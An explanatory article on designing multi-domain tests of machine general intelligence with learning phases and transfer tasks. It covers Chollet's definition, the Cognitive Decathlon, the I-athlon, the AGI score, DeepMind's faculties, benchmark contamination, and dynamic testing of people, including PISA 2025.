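# Testing machines for general intelligence across many domains, with learning phases and transfer tasks

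## What does a test with a learning phase and transfer tasks measure?

Most tests of artificial intelligence are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score different systems. A benchmark score measures what a system can do at the time of the test. Fewer tests are designed to measure how well a system learns. In these, the test-taker, a machine or a person, first gets a limited opportunity to study or practise something unfamiliar (the learning phase). It then takes an exam with the same tasks, instructions, resources and scoring for everyone (the standardised assessment). Finally, it attempts a task that differs from what it practised, but that it can do better if it learned from the practice (the transfer task).

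Such tests bear on general intelligence, the ability to perform well, and to learn to perform well, across a wide range of tasks. In machines, this is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In her Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traced the term's popularity to the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some researchers felt at the time that their field had narrowed to systems built for single tasks, such as Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the champion Garry Kasparov, and they wanted to return to the old goal of a broadly capable machine.

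### Skill, and the ability to acquire it

Suppose that two AI systems, A and B, are tested on a board game invented last week. Players slide stones around a seven-by-seven board and capture an enemy stone by trapping it between two of their own in a row or column. Before any practice, each system wins about 10 games in 100 against a fixed opponent. After an hour of practice, each wins 70. The examiners then change one rule so that stones can also be trapped along diagonals, and they tell both systems about the change. A wins 64 of the next 100 games. B wins 18, mostly because it keeps leaving stones open to diagonal capture.

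These invented numbers illustrate a real problem. Until the rule changed, nobody could have used the scores to tell A and B apart. Both could play the game under the original rules, but only A had learned it in a way that still helped when the game changed slightly.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet explained why a fixed test misses this. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so we can fairly take the skill as a sign of a general ability to learn. The inference fails for a machine because its developers can produce the skill by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying more practice data than any person could get through. Chollet's example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, though only in a restricted version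 with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet accepted measuring skill where skill is the whole purpose. Someone who only wants a chess program should test it at chess. The problem arises when people treat a chess score as evidence of ability at everything else.

Language models can also score well on a test by memorising it. They train on enormous collections of text and code, which may include the test itself, a problem that researchers call contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a recent case. After answering a test question, Baidu's model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out the next questions in the test, in order and with the right answers, though none of them was in its input. Its average over 20 benchmarks was 85.2, the best of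 four models. When the researchers marked as wrong every question that the model had reproduced in this way, its average fell to 68.6, the worst of the four. The recount is harsh, since a model may well be able to solve a question that it has also memorised, but a ranking that changes this much is a poor guide to ability. OpenAI gave a similar reason in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* for dropping that popular test, which is built from real software bugs. Every leading model it examined could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some of the tasks.

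*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* provides evidence closer to the board game. It tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on slightly altered versions of the same tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The drops alone do not prove recall, since the altered tasks may be harder, and both models kept most of their scores. The paper also describes a finding by Schaeffer and Räuker that looks much more like system B. In 23% of its attempts at another programming test, Kimi K3.1 stated grading rules that appeared only in the hidden part of the test. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept applying the old one.

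### Chollet's definition

Chollet's solution was to define intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains relative to what it started with and its later experience. The measure depends on four quantities besides skill.

One is the scope, the range of tasks over which someone wants to judge the system. Intelligence, on this view, is always relative to a scope, and Chollet thought that the only one we can meaningfully use at present is the range of tasks that matter to people. Another is prior knowledge, whatever useful information about a task the system contains before it starts. The third is experience, the information it receives while learning. Only relevant information that is new to the system counts here. If a fast learner masters a task in 10 steps and a slow one needs 100, Chollet charges the fast learner for 10 steps, even if it sits through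 the other 90. The last quantity, the difficulty of generalising, is the distance between what sufficed in practice and what the examination requires. Put schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over the scope, with more weight on the tasks that the assessors value more.

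Chollet made these terms exact by measuring information as the length of computer programs. Generalisation difficulty is based on the shortest program that would have performed perfectly during practice. It measures how much one would have to add to or change in that program for it to do well enough in the examination. If no change is needed, the generalisation difficulty is zero, and the task cannot reveal any intelligence in his sense, however high the score.

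He gave a small example of why the simplest lesson from practice may be the wrong one. A learner sees two labelled points on a line, where −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on a third point, −0.1, which is also "true". A clumsier program that stored the first two points and copied the label of the nearest one would have got it right. One might say that System B learned the short rule in its hour of practice.

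Nobody can calculate this formula for a real system because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet also called it impractical to measure prior knowledge in full. He recommended comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, and he did not offer his definition as the "one true" one. The definition is useful as a guide to what a test has to control. Under it, if two systems reach the same skill with the same practice, the one that knew less beforehand counts as more intelligent, even if the other is more useful.

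By this definition, A's success at the board game could also be misleading. If A's developers had trained it on thousands of trapping games, some of them with diagonals, the rule change would not have been new to A, and its 64 wins would be little evidence of learning. That is why Chollet wanted test tasks to be new to the developers as well as to the system.

### What each part of the design adds

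The learning phase limits how much experience a system gets during the test. It also lets testers calculate a gain score, the score after the phase minus the score before it, which separates what the system learned during the phase from what it could already do. In the example, both gains are 60 games. If B had won 65 games before practice and 70 afterwards, its gain would have been only 5.

Deciding what to limit in the learning phase is difficult. If the limit is one hour, for example, a machine can play far more games in that time than a person can.

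The standardised assessment makes the scores comparable. If A had faced a weaker opponent than B, or had read clearer instructions, a difference between their scores could come from the examination rather than the learning. But A and B get the same score on a standardised assessment under unchanged rules, and the same gain score, so only the transfer task distinguishes them. Changing one rule tests near transfer, to a task much like the practised one. To test far transfer, the examiners would change the content or the setting, for instance by seeing whether an hour with the trapping game helps A to learn a different game that also requires players to surround things.

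Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, separated these abilities in much the same way: learning a new domain quickly, coping with changes within that domain, and using that learning to learn another domain faster. They proposed testing these abilities with games whose rules the player has to discover in a limited number of attempts. A has shown that it can do the first two, but the example doesn't show whether it can do the third.

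*The Othello AI Arena* (Kim, 2025) describes a working test with a similar structure for the board game Othello. Developers can prepare on public boards, but the evaluation uses boards they have not seen. Some are larger or smaller than usual, some have blocked squares, and some have different rules, such as giving extra turns to the player with fewer pieces or making that player the winner. A system has about 60 seconds to explore each new board. It can check which moves are legal, simulate moves and see how the platform rates a position, but it must work out for itself how the rules have changed. By the end of that time, it must submit a strategy, which then plays against every other entrant's strategy with about ten seconds of thinking time per game.

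Because the strategy is a separate product, Kim could distinguish the quality of the play from the quality of the learning that produced it. The results so far are only hints, because they come from pilot runs and student projects. Strategies that stayed the same on every board showed a larger drop in performance on unseen boards than adaptive ones did, and subtle rule changes seemed harder to handle than board changes. The pilot also shows that a machine can learn quickly in clock time yet need far more games than a person. Kim's sample system played about 3,000 simulated games in its allotted minute, whereas a person typically needs three or four games to understand the rules and play at an intermediate level.

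### Domains, faculties and some terms of measurement

A board game is a narrow setting, and general intelligence is supposed to be broad. Test designers describe this breadth in terms of domains and faculties. A domain is an area of activity that tasks are taken from, such as science, language, art, sport or social life. A faculty is a mental ability, such as memory or reasoning, that tasks in many domains require.

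*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, holding back habits, switching between tasks). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the rest. Learning and memory are closely related but can fail separately. A system has a learning problem if it recalls old facts perfectly but cannot take in a correction, and a memory problem if it takes in the correction but later loses it.

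B may have collapsed because it learned the game badly, or because it learned the game well enough but could not suppress a habit that was no longer useful. Burnell and colleagues would class that kind of suppression as an executive function. One game can't show which explanation is right, but the examiners could run similar tests in other domains. They could teach B an invented language and then move the verb to the end of the sentence, let it practise with a piece of laboratory equipment and then swap what two of the valves do, or have it join a group with its own customs and then change one of them. If B keeps following the old rule in every domain, the weakness probably lies in a faculty that all these domains share. If it does so only in the board game, the cause is more likely something specific to board games.

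Three more terms come from testing people. Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated. It needs particular care with current AI systems, which can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The difference between 64 and 18 wins in 100 games is far too large to be luck, but the difference between 64 and 60 could be luck. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that testers say it measures. If B owed its 70 wins to a copy of the game in its training data, its score could be perfectly reliable and still have no validity as a measure of learning. A human baseline is the human performance with which testers compare a machine's score. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring it on a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work under the same instructions and with the same tools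 as the machine.

### No agreed definition of AGI

Even a reliable and valid test of this kind would not resolve whether a machine has reached AGI to everyone's satisfaction, because people disagree about what AGI is. IEEE's reference page *Artificial general intelligence* describes AGI as a research goal with no agreed test. Two of the disputed criteria are most relevant here. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is mainly a criterion of breadth. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a test built from unfamiliar games, requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

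Different definitions of AGI can give opposite verdicts on the same machine. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on a full profile of human abilities or on the efficiency of learning did not. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and used sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not hold for newer systems. Even if the verdicts change, the definitions still concern different quantities, so better evidence about one will not settle a dispute about another.

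A machine could meet one criterion and fail the other. One system might play a thousand games very well, after training on a huge amount of data for each, and still be unable to play a new one. Another might learn any board game in an hour but be unable to learn anything else. The psychologist Alison Gopnik wrote in Scientific American that general intelligence doesn't exist, in machines or in people. She argued that different abilities can work against each other, as in young children, who learn fast and flexibly and for related reasons are poor at long-term planning. If she is right, a single score for "general intelligence" would hide these trade-offs. Testers can avoid that by using a battery, a set of separate tests given to the same test-taker, with the results reported together. If each domain has a learning phase and a transfer task, a battery can show how well a system learns and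 how widely, without assuming that the two go together.

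## What multi-domain tests of machine intelligence have experts designed?

Researchers have been designing test batteries for machines since the early 1990s, when Steven Vere proposed a "cognitive decathlon". *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon* (Simpson and Twardy, 2008) describes his idea as a series of mental "events" in which systems would be ranked by their total score. A system could lose every event to a specialist and still rank first among the generalists. Part of Vere's purpose was to give the builders of broadly capable systems a contest of their own, because such systems tend to look poor next to programs built for one task.

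In 2003, Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, suggested that the field could use a set of tasks psychologists had already made, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a popular IQ test. The questions a machine gets wrong on an IQ test show where it is weak. Failing the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who converses with it cannot tell it from a person, reveals little about what went wrong. Others proposed school examinations for the same purpose.

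Simpson and Twardy liked the approach but not the test. They cited a very simple 960-line program by Sanghi and Dowe that reached average human scores on several IQ tests by handling arithmetic, logic and pattern questions. The program did badly on three other tests, and its makers never tried it on the Wechsler scale, which relies more on language, so it doesn't refute Bringsjord's proposal. IQ tests also have no learning phase.

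In January 2005, DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held a workshop to find a "cognitive" counterpart to its successful Grand Challenge for vehicles. Participants received a report by the research organisation MITRE on why earlier proposals had failed. Its criteria for a good challenge, as Simpson and Twardy list them, were:

- a clear and compelling demonstration of cognition
- clear and simple measurement
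- results that break down into parts and show what a system lacks
- ambition without being unrealistic
- appeal to the general public
- motivation for researchers

The report added that tricks, brute computing power or brilliance at one thing should not be enough to succeed, and that the challenge should require several abilities working together. Requiring abilities to work together is hard to combine with the demand for results that break down into parts. A test that isolates each ability is easier to diagnose, but a bundle of separate programs, one per event, can pass it. Later designers repeatedly faced this problem.

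### The Cognitive Decathlon

DARPA also funded the first of these designs that included a full list of tasks, as part of a programme to build software agents modelled on the brain. Mueller, in *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* (2008), described it as a modified Turing test. He argued that any such test involves three choices: what kind of behaviour to examine, whose behaviour to compare it with, and how close the match must be. Turing tests usually examine conversation, compare the machine with an adult, and require a perfect match. Mueller's team chose physical tasks as well as language, and compared the machine with a typical two-year-old. At first the machine would only have to do as well as the child. Later it would also have to reproduce well-established patterns in human performance, such as typical errors.

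The machine would control the eyes, arms and hands of either a robot or a figure in a photorealistic virtual world. The test had 23 tasks in six groups.

| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Vision | Judge whether two objects are the same, including when they differ only in size or one is rotated; judge whether two events are the same |
| Search and navigation | Spot a target; reach it around obstacles; find a short route through several targets; search hiding places; learn where a target is most likely to be |
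| Manual control and learning | Copy hand movements; handle objects with one hand, then with two; copy the use of a device; copy what someone was trying to achieve |
| Knowledge | Remember which objects appeared in a room; sort new objects into learned categories |
| Language and concepts | Learn nouns, adjectives, prepositions, verbs, and verbs that relate several objects |
| Simple motor control | Move the eyes; reach for targets |

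Mueller's team based the list on what children can do by 24 months, according to a standard developmental profile. They also preferred tasks that psychologists had already studied closely, so that there would be human results for comparison. These two criteria sometimes conflict. For instance, the route-finding task is a version of the travelling salesman problem, and the human result that Mueller gives for it (routes about 5% longer than the best possible) is better than one would expect from a toddler.

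One stated goal was for agents to learn skills and knowledge rather than have programmers supply them. Several tasks therefore contain a small learning phase. In the device task, the agent gets a mechanical arm or a remote-controlled vehicle that it has never used, and presses buttons until it has worked out what they do. An instructor then uses the device to reach a goal while the agent watches the controls, so the agent can repeat the same presses. In the next task, the agent sees only what the device does, not the instructor's controls, and has to achieve the same goal in a similar way. It can't copy the presses, so it needs to have understood the device.

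The language tasks go further and include what Mueller calls "transfer trials". The agent sees examples with spoken descriptions and then answers yes-or-no questions about others. For a verb, it must recognise the action when new actors perform it in a new situation. In one search task, the chance of finding the target in each place may change partway through, and the agent should notice and start exploring again. This is all near transfer, but it is built into the tasks.

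Nobody ran the full test, because the programme's later phases went unfunded and no team built the agents meant to take it. *A Partial Implementation of the BICA Cognitive Decathlon* describes a software version of some of the tasks that both people and artificial agents can attempt. This version focuses on skills where people behave differently from common AI methods.

### Checking the list against a model of human abilities

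Mueller's list came from child development. In the same year, Simpson and Twardy compared it with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model of human mental abilities, which psychologists derived from test scores. If people who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the two tests may draw on the same ability. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such groups of tests. John Carroll applied it in a review of about 1,500 studies. The CHC model combines his results with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn.

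The model is a hierarchy. Below general intelligence are broad abilities, and below each of those are between 2 and 14 narrow ones. The version that Simpson and Twardy used has ten broad abilities:

- fluid intelligence, for reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- crystallised intelligence, or acquired knowledge
- quantitative knowledge
- reading and writing
- short-term memory
- long-term storage and retrieval
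- visual processing
- auditory processing
- processing speed, over a few minutes
- reaction speed, over seconds or less

Induction, for example, is a narrow ability within fluid intelligence. The model's users recommend measuring a broad ability with at least two tests of different narrow abilities. Otherwise, an assessment meant to measure fluid intelligence may measure only induction.

Simpson and Twardy labelled each of the 23 tasks with the abilities they thought it required. Vision and memory were well covered. They recommended adding tests of fluid intelligence, reading and writing, quantitative knowledge, processing speed and reaction speed. A few of the search tasks already tested reasoning or speed to some extent, but no task involved reading or arithmetic. Two-year-olds can't read or do arithmetic, so some of these gaps result from the choice of target rather than oversight.

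The comparison also exposed gaps in the CHC model, which psychologists still debate. The Decathlon's movement tasks fell mostly outside the model, so a test battery that followed it exactly would omit most physical abilities. The model also has no direct measure of attention or causal understanding.

To fill the gaps, Simpson and Twardy turned to computerised tests that the company NTI had developed to assess people in particular jobs. One of them, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, closely resembles the rule change in the board game. The test-taker matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which one counts, and is told only "right" or "wrong" after each attempt. After six correct answers in a row, the rule changes without warning. Someone who keeps sorting by the old rule makes the same kind of mistake as system B. Simpson and Twardy expected the task to be easy for a machine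 with a suitable learning mechanism.

Simpson and Twardy were more worried about the instructions. If an agent already knows the task, it is a special-purpose program. Otherwise, it must first understand an explanation of the task, which may be harder than doing it. They also saw that a collection of small programs could pass the NTI tests one by one. One partial answer was a test that switches between tasks at irregular intervals, so the test-taker must remember one task's requirements while doing another. They imagined a website where researchers could submit their agents for testing, but left the battery unfinished.

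### The I-athlon

*I-athlon* (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016), a paper by three IBM researchers, returned to the idea of a decathlon and set seven requirements for a replacement for the Turing test. The test should reward rational behaviour whether or not it is humanlike, exercise several dimensions of intelligence together, take little human work to create and score, use objective scoring where possible, measure gradual progress, be hard for a narrow system to pass, and be hard to game.

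The first requirement departs clearly from Mueller, who wanted agents to end up making human errors. The others are mostly practical. Software would generate the tests, much as websites generate distorted words to keep out bots. A few settings would control the difficulty, and researchers could reproduce any test exactly from a stored number. Every event would use the same five levels, four for degrees of human proficiency and a fifth for performance beyond it. Each event would draw on a few dimensions at once to keep a bundle of narrow programs from succeeding.

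Adams and colleagues described 21 candidate events. Eight concern understanding or producing images, diagrams, speech, text, sound or video. Others cover reasoning, planning, everyday physics, translation and the control of a body. Unlike Mueller's list, theirs also has events for creativity, imagination, collaboration, competition and initiative. In the imagination event, for example, a system receives objects and characters from different domains and invents a plausible scenario that includes them all.

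These more unusual events are also the hardest to score automatically. The four events that Adams and colleagues worked out in some detail were stacking blocks, putting shuffled video frames in order, acting in a virtual environment and identifying overlapping objects. A computer can check whether a tower is tall enough, but it's much less clear how to grade a scenario's plausibility without a human judge. The social events have another weakness. In the collaboration event, a system has to describe how a group of agents could reach a goal, so a good planner could do well without working with anyone.

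In one event, called "learning", a system reads a collection of documents and answers questions about them. There is no test beforehand, so a system that already knew the subject could score as well as one that had just learned it. The event for controlling a body is closer to a transfer task, because it gives a bonus for adapting when the system gains or loses a sensor or a limb during the test. The article was a proposal with an appeal for collaborators, and it reported no results.

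### Ten abilities and a percentage

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and his coauthors base their definition on the CHC model, which Simpson and Twardy had used to check a test. They represent their standard of a well-educated adult as ten abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI. They chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, but accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

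| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
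| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

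OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025. An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%.

The framework describes tasks rather than setting fixed questions. Anyone can judge by hand whether a system can do each task, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the framework hard to train for, and the paper recommends rephrasing questions in case a system has seen them. But the framework is less standardised than an examination, because two graders who choose different tests could reach different totals. The paper allows this and leaves readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

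The row most relevant to learning is long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero. Its tasks include remembering the name of someone met the day before, following a user's preferences over time, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. In effect, each task has a learning phase, a delay, and a test. A system can hide this weakness by keeping everything in its context window, the text it can process at once. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they fail when a task needs information accumulated over days or weeks.

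One other test of learning, worth one percentage point, requires working out an unstated rule from feedback, as in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. GPT-5 scored zero on it. Seventeen years earlier, Simpson and Twardy had expected the right kind of machine to find it easy.

The *A Definition of AGI* website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but newer models have prompted bolder claims. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. In response, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. One was a set of ten very different tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. The paper found strong results in many areas, but nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some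 of the other proposed dimensions.

A new total would also leave out some of the progress. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. But the scale stops at the level of an educated adult, so Astra could not earn more than the 10% for mathematics that GPT-5 already had. Most of the points GPT-5 lacked were in memory, vision and speed.

### DeepMind's faculties and the contest to test them

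The ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2026 resemble the CHC abilities but are based on a wider range of evidence. The CHC model rests mainly on patterns in test scores, while the DeepMind researchers also used laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. They list attention, metacognition, learning and social cognition as separate faculties, but *A Definition of AGI* omits these or divides them among other abilities. Reading, mathematics and general knowledge, which make up 30% of the AGI score, are only parts of larger faculties in the DeepMind list.

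Learning gets the most detailed treatment of any of these designs, with six kinds:

- forming concepts from examples
- associating things that occur together
- learning from reward and punishment
- learning by watching others
- acquiring a skill through practice
- learning language, including programming languages

Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from material in their context, and argue that a robust system should also retain what it learns over time. Social cognition covers reading social cues, understanding what others think and want, and skills such as cooperation and negotiation. Generation includes controlling a body.

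Burnell and colleagues left out creativity on purpose. A creative work is supposed to be both new and good, but people disagree about what is good, especially when the work is unlike anything before it. The researchers would instead test some of the processes behind creativity, such as producing many distinct ideas. That is easier to score, but a system could produce many distinct ideas for a painting without being able to paint a good one.

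This taxonomy has not yet led to a test. The paper's ability profiles describe invented systems. The authors found that existing benchmarks had large gaps in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and that many of the good ones were fully public and so open to contamination.

DeepMind held a contest to fill the gaps on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. Entrants had from March 17 to April 16, 2026 to design tests of those four faculties or of executive functions and try them on leading models. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes, with two awards of $10,000 for each faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000.

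The results came out on June 1. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech that also promotes certain software tools, reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. This is a test of metacognition, so it doesn't fill the gap in learning. The article also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that AI had obviously written another winning entry. Those complaints are weak evidence about the test itself, since a badly written entry can contain good tasks. It would be better to check whether the winning tests separate systems that learn from systems that don't.

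DeepMind's next Kaggle contest was instead about how reliable language models are. Kelly (2026) announced it in *Humanity's First Exam* in November, along with a test of 544 prompts on the same subject.

### Learning, transfer and the missing domains

Vere's proposal and the DARPA criteria came without tasks of their own. The other designs differ a good deal in what they cover.

| Design | Learning | Transfer | Art | Sport | Social tasks |
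|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Decathlon (Mueller) | Words, categories, devices, hiding places | New examples of learned words and categories; changed hiding places | None | Basic movement only | Copying another's goal |
| I-athlon (Adams and colleagues) | One event, from documents | Bonus for adapting to a changed body | Creativity and imagination, not specifically artistic | Describing team strategies | Collaboration, initiative, interaction |
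| *A Definition of AGI* | Retaining new information; finding a hidden rule | A changed sorting rule | Making images, rhythm, musical judgement | None | Understanding others' beliefs; recognising expressions |
| DeepMind's faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Six kinds, without a finished test | Not a separate ability | Creativity left out | Motor control, as a form of output | Social cues, others' minds, cooperation, negotiation |

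Mueller's test, the oldest of the four, includes the most transfer. His agents were supposed to learn like children, so his team had to check whether they could apply a word learned from one object to another. *A Definition of AGI* aims to establish whether a system has each ability, which it can do largely without teaching the system anything. None of the four reports a gain score or tests far transfer, which is whether practice in one domain helps in a different one.

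Sport is almost absent from all four lists, even those of the two designs named after an athletic contest, partly because the lists consist mainly of faculties and basic skills. A tester could cover the memory, attention and reasoning items entirely with on-screen puzzles and still not find out whether the system can learn a laboratory technique, a style of drawing or a team's way of playing.

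## How is a learning phase built, and how is learning scored?

None of these four designs has a full learning phase with tests before and after it. Psychologists have used that arrangement with people for decades and call it dynamic testing. *Dynamic Testing* (Grigorenko and Sternberg, 1998) reviewed its main forms. In all of them, people learn during the test, so examiners can try to measure their potential to learn as well as what they already know.

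### Testing people while they learn

An ordinary exam is a static test. The examiner sets tasks, gives no help and records what the test-taker can do. Hahm's *Dynamic Testing*, a slide summary of the review, gives the example of a student who has never had a calculus lesson but could master the subject in a few days. On a static calculus test, this student looks the same as one who could never learn it.

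The idea of testing with help goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who compared what children can do alone with what they can do with an adult's help. Milton Budoff turned this into a test-teach-retest procedure for children who were doing badly at school. He gave them a standard test, coached them according to set instructions, and repeated the test a day later and again a month later. Some children scored well from the start, some improved after coaching, and some did not improve. A single test would not have separated the last two groups, because both began with low scores.

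Another approach is to count hints. When the test-taker gets stuck, the examiner gives a vague hint, then more specific ones until the test-taker solves the problem. Test-takers who need fewer hints score higher. The weakness is that the count treats all hints as equal, even though the second may barely help and the third may give away the answer.

Reuven Feuerstein's method gives examiners much more freedom to change the order and difficulty of the tasks and direct the child's attention as they see fit. The result depends heavily on the examiner, and according to Hahm, most studies found no evidence that the method worked. *Dynamic assessment* (Elliott, Resing and Beckmann, 2018) distinguishes dynamic testing, which uses teaching to improve a measurement, from dynamic assessment, which aims to find out how to help a particular child. Ranking machines requires dynamic testing in this sense.

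Even with scripted teaching, a higher score on the retest may not be due to the teaching, because people often do better on a test they have taken before. Hahm reports that retaking the test explained a large part of the improvement in dynamic tests. To measure this effect, examiners need a comparison group that takes both tests with no teaching in between.

### Does it predict better than a single test?

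According to Hahm, the 1998 review found that dynamic tests did not predict later achievement better than static ones, although supporters had hoped they would. Grigorenko and Sternberg concluded that the approach had great potential but had not yet fully realised it.

Later researchers asked whether a dynamic test adds anything to static scores, and here the evidence is more favourable. *Dynamic assessment as a predictor of reading development* (Dixon, Oxley and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2008 review by Caffrey and colleagues that covered 24 studies. Static and dynamic scores correlated about equally well with later achievement, but the dynamic scores also explained some differences between children that the static scores did not.

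Dixon and colleagues then reviewed 18 studies of reading. After they accounted for static tests, dynamic tests of basic word-reading skills explained a further 1% to 21% of the differences in growth in children's word-reading accuracy. For reading comprehension, dynamic tests of children's understanding of word parts explained a further 4% to 33%. These ranges are too wide to predict how much a new dynamic test would help. Many of the studies were also small, with a median sample of 120 children.

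Dynamic tests have a clearer advantage with beginners. Most children who have not yet learned to read score near zero on a static reading test, so their scores can't show who will learn quickly. None of the 18 studies directly examined whether dynamic tests are fairer to children from different cultures and language backgrounds, as supporters hope.

Elliott and colleagues explain why even a good dynamic test may predict badly. They imagine a pupil, Olivia, who struggles at school but shows a lot of untapped potential in a dynamic assessment. If her school never changes how it teaches her, her marks will stay low and the prediction will be wrong. Similarly, a machine might learn well in a test where it can keep notes, then learn nothing in a product where it can't.

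### A learning phase in PISA 2025

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. PISA included Learning in the Digital World for the first time in 2025. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Learning in the Digital World Framework (Second Draft)* (2023) describes nine half-hour units, each built around a computer tool that students learn to use. Each student takes two units. The Conservation unit is about a marine ecosystem.

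It starts with a short introduction and four or five quick questions that test whether students can read graphs and make predictions from data, which the later tasks require. Students get no feedback or learning resources at this stage.

In the Learn phase, which comes next, an on-screen tutor shows the student how to use the tool, which represents an ecosystem as connected blocks. If a student repeatedly fails to carry out a step, the software demonstrates it. Students then do practice tasks in which they use a biologist's report to complete a model of a turtle population, run the model and compare its output with real data. In the last task, they investigate what happens when an outside factor disturbs the ecosystem. After each task, students rate their own performance and see a worked solution with explanations.

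In the Apply phase, the student builds a larger model with several underwater species. Everyone then gets a correct model, so a student who failed to build one does not lose marks twice. The student adds fishing to this model and looks for the highest fishing rate at which the coral survives. The worked solutions from the Learn phase remain available. The unit ends with questions about effort, feelings and performance.

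Each phase has a time limit, with a warning one minute before the end. Software does all the scoring and gives partial credit for useful steps towards a solution.

The simplest method OECD considered for estimating learning predicts each student's score on the later tasks from their answers to the opening questions. Suppose students who get two opening questions right usually score 50 later. If one of them scores 65, the extra 15 points are treated as a sign of learning. But four or five short questions can't capture everything a student already knows, so someone who had programmed before might score 65 without learning much during the test. OECD was also considering more complex models that estimate a student's mastery at several points in the unit.

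OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, published in September 2026, gives the first results. The average score for computational problem solving across OECD countries was 500 points. Macao had the highest average (572), followed by Singapore (563) and a group of four Chinese regions (560). About 64% of students in OECD countries reached Level 3, where students can build working programs and carry out basic controlled experiments. Only half both reached that level and showed basic proficiency in science, reading and mathematics. The lowest-scoring 5% were still mostly exploring the software.

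Within countries, these scores had an average correlation of 0.76 with science, 0.75 with mathematics and 0.69 with reading, while science and mathematics correlated at 0.88. OECD plausibly concludes that the new test measures a distinct set of skills, but the lower correlations do not show that the distinct part is learning. They could arise because programming is a different skill from school science, or because the scores are less reliable. The published score combines what students knew at the start with what they learned during the test. The full results and analysis are due in May 2027, and OECD's draft plans included profiles of how students learned.

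### What the designer has to decide

The material should be new to everyone who takes the test. Some of the reading studies that Dixon and colleagues reviewed do this by using unfamiliar symbols. In one, Dutch children learned to match speech sounds with Hebrew letters, then read Dutch words written in those letters. Language models have already been trained on Hebrew text, so their examiners would have to invent a new alphabet and keep it private until the test so that developers couldn't train on it.

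A pre-test should cover both the new material and the skills needed to learn it. In PISA, students take the pre-test before the tutorial. With a machine, it might be better to explain the interface first. Otherwise, a system could fail the pre-test by answering in the wrong format, then appear to have learned a lot once it fixed this.

Prior knowledge can sometimes hinder learning. The PISA draft notes that students with mistaken ideas may ignore data that contradict those ideas. It also describes a 2007 study by Wecker and colleagues, in which students who were more familiar with computers learned less from a digital science lesson because they tended to skim. Examiners therefore can't correct for prior knowledge by subtracting a fixed number of points.

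The designer also has to choose how to limit practice. Each kind of limit leaves something else uncontrolled.

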